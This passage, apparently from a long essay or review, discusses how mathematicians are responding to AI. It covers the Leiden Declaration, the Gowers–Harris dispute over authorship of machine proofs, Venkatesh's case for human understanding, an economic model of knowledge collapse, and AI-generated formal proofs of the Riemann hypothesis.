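The Declaration is the closest Harris comes to a practical programme, though he was only one of its authors. It grew out of a September 2025 workshop at Leiden University of about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. According to Harris in Boston Review, some of the drafters avoid AI entirely and others work with industry laboratories. The passages on what mathematicians expect from companies were a compromise, but everyone agreed that mathematicians should not help develop technology for warfare, oppression, mass surveillance or the undermining of democracy.

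The drafters begin from the statement that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence". They turn this position, which is Avigad's, into a set of duties. Individuals should consider whether a small or non-proprietary system would do, and whether it is worth waiting longer for a result to avoid a system whose makers do not share their values. Professional societies should provide lawyers for members who negotiate with companies, and support research laboratories that do not depend on industry money. Funders should consider these values when paying for joint projects, and governments should invest in public computing.

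Harris reads "autonomy" in the Declaration as unalienated labour and "flourishing" as understanding. He considers the text optimistic, although *Science* had called it "a public cry for help", because there would be no point in writing it if mathematicians no longer had a choice. As evidence that they still have one, he mentions a project that used AI, had Swiss public funding and included the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska among its authors, and another that ran a hundred-line program on a laptop.

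Venkatesh did not help draft the Declaration, but in March 2026 he published a paper of recommendations on the same problems, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, with Commelin, Ochigame, Mateja Jamnik and Lenny Taelman. All four co-authors had organized the Leiden workshop, and Jamnik and Ochigame also helped draft the Declaration.

The International Mathematical Union, which runs the congress and awards the Fields Medal, has endorsed the Leiden Declaration, whose *Signatories* page lists 4,440 names. A later protest drew support more quickly. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists published a statement on what they called a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics, a week after a machine had settled one of the field's biggest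 open problems. The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

Signatures don't bind companies, and the drafters admit that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. At the end of July, Harris could find no signatory who listed Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, although several people at the start-up AxiomMath had signed. The Declaration is more likely to have an effect through journals, societies and funding bodies, which can set conditions for mathematicians even if they can't set them for the laboratories.

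### Gowers and the question of authorship

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop and is glad that the Declaration exists, but he has not signed it. He is less certain than the drafters on several points. They want results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals and books, for instance, whereas he would count it a benefit of AI if a flood of papers brought down the present journal system. He also has doubts about the principle that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems.

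He asks the reader to imagine an AI system that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there, and turns its solutions into formal proofs. No human would have anything to take credit or responsibility for. He thinks this has already happened with Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. People explained the model's solution very well, and the model drew on difficult mathematics by humans, but nobody has credited a human with the solution itself, and Gowers thinks nobody should.

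Gowers is willing to give up the ownership of results partly because he is more afraid of losing the expertise needed to understand them. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the literature would survive, but no one would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people lost the motivation to spend years becoming experts. He would therefore give most of the credit to the person who digests a machine's solution and explains it to others, and much less to whoever typed in the question. This is close to Harris's way of life, since it puts the community that understands mathematics ahead of the stock of theorems.

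Harris replies in Silicon Reckoner that reasoning alone can't settle who counts as an author, because authorship is a social convention. He borrows examples from the historian Peter Galison's study of large collaborations in particle physics. In 1988 one collaboration ruled that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers, and that its engineers should be included on the first. Another at one time required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Harris's own criterion is that an author must intend to be one. If a huge pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. As for responsibility, no one proposed blaming the tank for the gas leak at Bhopal, though courts argued for decades over who was to blame.

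He is right that the physicists chose their rules, but they presumably had reasons, and others can judge whether those reasons were good. One reason for any such rule is to keep an honest record of where a result came from. OpenAI gave this reason when it argued, citing the Declaration, that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced.

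The example of the blocks also supports Gowers's position more than Harris seems to notice. If the blocks are not the author, nobody is, and that is roughly what Gowers believes about the distance problem. Gowers argues in his post only that no human should get the credit, although Harris describes him as wanting to open authorship to AI. Both could accept a result that has no author but comes with a full account of the human work behind it.

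Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, told Harris at the congress that he was not endorsing the Declaration, for the same reason as Gowers. Harris had been wondering whether to stipulate in future articles that nobody may formalize them. He knew he couldn't enforce this, but he wanted to show that a person can still decide how others use his work. Hales called the idea irresponsible and spoke of collapsing bridges and crashing aeroplanes, though he later explained that he had been thinking of dangerous software errors. Harris found that prospect remote, and said he was convinced that formalized mathematics would accompany autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He counts this as another difference that deduction cannot resolve, but it is partly a disagreement about what people will do with formal proofs, and there will eventually be evidence about that.

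## If machines prove the theorems, what becomes of human understanding?

Venkatesh and Harris both think that people still have to develop their own understanding after a machine has supplied the proof. Venkatesh bases his argument on how human minds handle mathematics, while Harris bases his on how mathematicians share it. By the end of 2026, machines had proved enough well-known theorems to provide some test of both arguments.

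### The human part of a formal proof

In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), Venkatesh begins with an earlier attempt to mechanize mathematics. Around 1900, paradoxes about infinite sets and other surprises had made mathematicians distrust their intuition. David Hilbert rebuilt geometry on explicit axioms, and supposedly remarked that one should be able to replace points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer glasses. If the reasoning depended only on the stated rules, a misleading mental picture of a line could not introduce errors.

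Several American mathematicians then looked for the neatest axioms for other structures. One of them, Edward Huntington, considered a new symbol that abbreviates a particular combination of the basic ones. The axioms determine what one can prove about the symbol, but they don't explain why anyone singled out that combination or asked the question that a given theorem answers. Huntington attributed these choices to "human volition". Venkatesh concludes that writing mathematics formally puts the human element "out of sight and out of mind" without removing it.

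His most striking example is a definition of a group that consists of one axiom. Textbooks usually give three or four short ones, such as the rule that every element has an inverse, which undoes it. William McCune used a theorem prover called OTTER to show that a single equation is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Every group satisfies this equation, because almost everything on the left cancels and leaves u. The converse, that anything satisfying the equation must be a group, is hard to prove. OTTER's proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and invites readers to work out how to get from each to the next. John Robinson pointed out in 1965 that people traditionally keep every step of a proof small enough to grasp in a single act, but a computer doesn't need that limit. Breaking OTTER's steps into smaller ones would make the proof unmanageably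 long.

Venkatesh could never use this definition in his course. He admits that he doesn't really know the usual axioms for a group. When he has to state them, he imagines examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until they separate one from the other. He thinks about groups with a "muddle" of examples, properties and pictures, and needs the axioms mainly to tell other people what a group is.

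### One problem, two proofs

The essay also discusses a machine proof that is easy to read. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, solved the problem of finding all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n.

The only solution is a = b = 1, which makes both numbers 2 for every n. The pair a = 1, b = 2, for example, fails. The two numbers are then 3 and 2ⁿ + 1, and the second is a multiple of 3 only when n is odd, so the greatest common divisor alternates forever between 3 (n odd) and 1 (n even).

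Venkatesh's training led him to choose a prime p and work modulo p, which means keeping only the remainders on division by p. If the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, then p must divide both numbers for every large n or for none. Some algebra with the modular counterpart of logarithms suggested to him that a problem would arise when p divides ab + 1. He only sketches the rest, but the missing steps are short.

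Suppose p does divide ab + 1. Then ab leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by p, and p divides neither a nor b. The remainders of successive powers repeat in a cycle, so some k makes aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1. If n is one less than a multiple of k, then a × aⁿ leaves remainder 1. Since a × (−b) also leaves remainder 1, aⁿ and −b have the same remainder, and p divides aⁿ + b. By the same reasoning, it divides bⁿ + a.

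This happens for infinitely many n, so p would have to divide both numbers for every large n, including multiples of k. For those n, aⁿ and bⁿ leave remainder 1, so p must divide b + 1 and a + 1. Then a and b both leave the same remainder as −1, so ab leaves remainder 1. But ab also leaves the same remainder as −1, and both can be true only if p is 2.

Hence ab + 1 has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2. If it were 4 or more, ab would leave remainder 3 on division by 4, so one of the numbers, say a, would leave remainder 1 and the other remainder 3. Then aⁿ + b would always be a multiple of 4, but bⁿ + a would be a multiple of 4 only for odd n, so the greatest common divisor would never become constant. The remaining possibility is ab + 1 = 2, which gives a = b = 1.

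AlphaProof worked modulo ab + 1. The same two kinds of n then finish the problem immediately, without finding prime factors or treating 2 separately. They show that ab + 1 would have to divide both a + 1 and b + 1, so it can't be larger than either, which forces a and b to equal 1. If a = 2 and b = 7, for example, ab + 1 is 15. Venkatesh would consider 3 and 5 one at a time, whereas AlphaProof works with 15 directly. When n is 3, the two numbers are 15 and 345, and their greatest common divisor is 15. When n is 4, they are 23 and 2,403, and their greatest common divisor is 1.

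Venkatesh doesn't know why the program chose ab + 1, though he suggests it may in effect have tried many moduli. He prefers to work modulo a prime because he can then divide by anything except zero, so school algebra still works and one method serves for many problems. Modulo 15, division can fail, since 3 × 5 leaves remainder 0 although neither factor does. Keeping track of this takes him some effort, but there is no particular reason it should be hard for a program. He therefore thinks that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out to mathematicians partly because it suits human psychology. The habit of dividing freely can also mislead them. His first version of the argument contained an unjustified division modulo p − 1, which he noticed only when he wrote it down for the essay.

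The example shows that people and machines may tend to use different tools, but it is weak evidence that machines will produce mathematics people can't follow. AlphaProof's choice of ab + 1 leads to a shorter proof than Venkatesh's, and anyone who can follow his proof can follow AlphaProof's. But the shorter proof doesn't give a reason for trying ab + 1. Venkatesh's does, because the primes that cause trouble are exactly the prime factors of ab + 1.

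### How mathematicians have changed their own concepts

Venkatesh's historical cases are better evidence that concepts depend on the available tools. In the late nineteenth century Heinrich Weber studied modular functions, which are highly symmetrical and important in number theory. The most elegant theory uses a single function, j. Weber often used a more elaborate set of functions because he calculated by hand and their values were simpler. At √−11, one of them has a value that solves x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0. The corresponding value of j solves a cubic equation whose last coefficient has fifteen digits. Venkatesh notes that the difference matters little to someone with a modern computer.

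But Weber's functions did more than save labour. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, used the relations between them to solve a famous problem of Carl Friedrich Gauss's. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, partly because Weber's work contained imprecisions and partly because Heegner was an outsider. Venkatesh suspects that another reason was that Weber's explicit style had gone out of fashion. If he is right, a change of concepts that mathematicians had made themselves made it harder for experts to recognise a correct proof. This makes it easier to believe his prediction that machines could lead to a thorough rewriting of mathematical language.

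### Stories and a shared culture

In the discussion Quanta Magazine recorded at the 2026 congress, Venkatesh compared doing mathematics to storytelling. He said he explores a landscape and wonders how to describe it in a way that will engage his colleagues. Proofs, he suggested, are perhaps "part of the grammar". He said that mathematics is both a science and a humanity, but that mathematicians have emphasised the science since the Second World War, partly because it is easier to fund. He hopes they will respond to AI by embracing the humanistic side and valuing human understanding more.

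One of the hosts asked whether mathematics would still be fun if machines could do all of it better. Venkatesh recalled that when he arrived at graduate school, he met people he knew he would never equal, but he was still happy to spend his life on the subject.

In his essay, Venkatesh explains why telling the story is more than presentation. He adopts Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". You may forget what a right angle is, but you are unlikely to remember it slightly wrongly, so the idea passes intact from one person to another. Advanced concepts can be passed on this reliably only after years of training, and Venkatesh warns that mathematicians can't take the institutions that provide that training for granted.

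Harris, in Boston Review, likewise holds that people need a shared culture to establish mathematical understanding. He draws this lesson from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems. Andrew Blumberg, one of the organisers, told him that readers tend to believe a working mathematician has offered a proof in good faith, because mathematicians care about their reputations. A machine has no such constraint and can produce wrong proofs endlessly.

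A proof assistant can reject incorrect proofs, but Harris doesn't think that checking a proof makes anyone wiser. He takes the word from the Russian mathematician Yuri Manin, who said a good proof is one "that makes us wiser". When Hales's team completed the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, Hales said that the referees' opinion of its correctness no longer mattered. Harris observes that nobody claimed the project had made people wiser.

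He uses the Riemann hypothesis to explain what he thinks is missing. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are in a certain sense distributed as randomly as possible. Harris considered the existing computer evidence for it as good as a proof for any commercial purpose, but mathematicians still wanted a proof because they wanted to know the reason. Gowers uses the term "no-coincidence principle" for the underlying belief that if something outrageously unlikely happens in mathematics, there is an explanation for it.

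"Wiser" is a hard standard to apply because the philosophers Harris cites disagree about whether understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, being able to reason that way oneself, or something else. He also acknowledges that some people learn from formalizing. Emily Riehl, for instance, argues that translating a proof for a computer reveals "invisible mathematics" that the version on paper hides. So his argument is strongest when a machine also does the translating and nobody has to work through the steps.

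### Could mathematical knowledge collapse?

Harris borrowed his title from a theoretical model in economics. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider people who need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. A doctor, for example, has to know medicine in general and what is wrong with a particular patient, and the details of the case are no use without the general knowledge. When people work to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that the next generation inherits. Each contribution is too small to benefit the person who makes it, so nobody takes it into account when deciding how hard to work.

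General knowledge also goes out of date, as when new diseases appear. If X measures how precisely a community knows the general facts, then from one period to the next

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + Eₜ) + D

where E is the information that everyone's effort adds and D measures how fast the world changes. If people stop making an effort, E is zero and 1/X grows by D every period. Starting from X = 1 with D = 0.1, precision halves in ten periods and continues to fall towards zero.

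In the model, AI advises each person on their own case. Its advice is helpful, so people sensibly put in less effort, and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. Effort is then less worthwhile for them too, because they have less general knowledge to apply to their own cases. General knowledge collapses only if people's effort responds strongly to changes in its reward and the AI's advice is accurate enough. Past a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero whatever its starting level. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and deliberately making the advice less precise can prevent the collapse. Harris quotes the outcome in which "all human knowledge is ultimately destroyed" but doesn't set out these conditions.

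The model doesn't carry over to mathematics in an obvious way. Theorems don't go out of date, so D is zero and X can never fall, even if nobody does any work. It makes more sense to let X stand for what living people understand, which does decline as mathematicians retire and forget. Gowers's imagined pandemic, which kills the mathematicians and spares the library, is an extreme case. Venkatesh similarly calls the axioms of a group a "spore", complete but lifeless until a listener makes the mental effort to revive them.

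The basic model also differs from mathematics in that its AI discovers no general knowledge, whereas a machine that proves theorems plainly does. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates new knowledge without human effort, and in that version some general knowledge survives the collapse. Unlike the people in the model, mathematicians gain recognition for what they add to shared knowledge. That recognition should protect them as long as it lasts, but automation may weaken it.

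The economists' model fits mathematics most closely in teaching. Kontorovich told the congress that test scores now form two peaks. Some students ask an AI system to explain a word they don't know, instead of waiting five days for the professor's office hours, and they learn faster. Others have it do their homework and then fail the test. The economists draw the same distinction between information that makes effort more valuable and information that replaces it. This is only classroom experience, but it suggests that the model is more useful as a warning about how mathematicians are trained than about what will happen to their theorems.

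### What people have learned from the machines' proofs

In June 2026 Harris wrote that when mathematicians imagine AI making them obsolete, they often picture it proving the Riemann hypothesis. Many describe this as a nightmare in which "a million-line proof" marks the defeat of human understanding. The proof that Alpöge released five months later was 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he explained that written versions exceeded 250,000 pages.

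The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as Lean's shared library states it, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. These checks settled whether the hypothesis is true, but most of what people learned from them was about the code rather than the primes. Venkatesh's essay quotes Stephanie Dick on an earlier example. The mathematicians she studied, who worked with a theorem prover called AURA, gained insight into the program's behaviour instead of the problem they had given it.

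Work on the mathematics began almost as quickly. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. According to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the guide derives the hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes. He proves the estimates from published theorems. He reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language but proves none of them outright. Readers could therefore follow part of the proof within two days, but they still had to trust Lean for the central step.

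On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000, so the length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how hard it is to read. Venkatesh imagines a formal language in which one could judge how difficult a person would find an argument by counting the occurrences of a particular symbol. But he thinks inventing a language that truly followed mathematical thinking would amount to modelling part of the brain.

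The proof also seems to depend heavily on human concepts. Torres reports that Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, and that Terence Tao, on a first look, found much of the Langlands programme in it. If they are right, number theorists have a good chance of understanding it, and the rewriting of mathematical language that Venkatesh predicted has not started with this proof. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects that people will need years to distil its ideas.

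Proofs written for people can be very hard to check as well. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same result, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had found problems in the draft, and Vakil added a note saying so. Anyone who spends years on the Lean proof at least knows that it is correct.

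However, a machine's check does not necessarily cover the explanation that people read. Harris had asked how anyone would know that a formal proof expresses the same understanding as the written proof beside it. Torres describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October 2026 that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is proved, but the computer checked a different argument from the written one, so readers can't rely on that check to confirm the written argument.

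People absorbed the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane much faster. The AI model had constructed an arrangement of points with more pairs exactly one unit apart than Erdős had thought possible. A week later, people used ideas from that construction to settle the sum-product problem, which is about whether a set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. The numbers 1 to 5 give only nine sums but fourteen products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give nine products but fifteen sums. Mathematicians had conjectured that for a set of n numbers, at least one of these two counts must be close to n² when n is large, but this is false.
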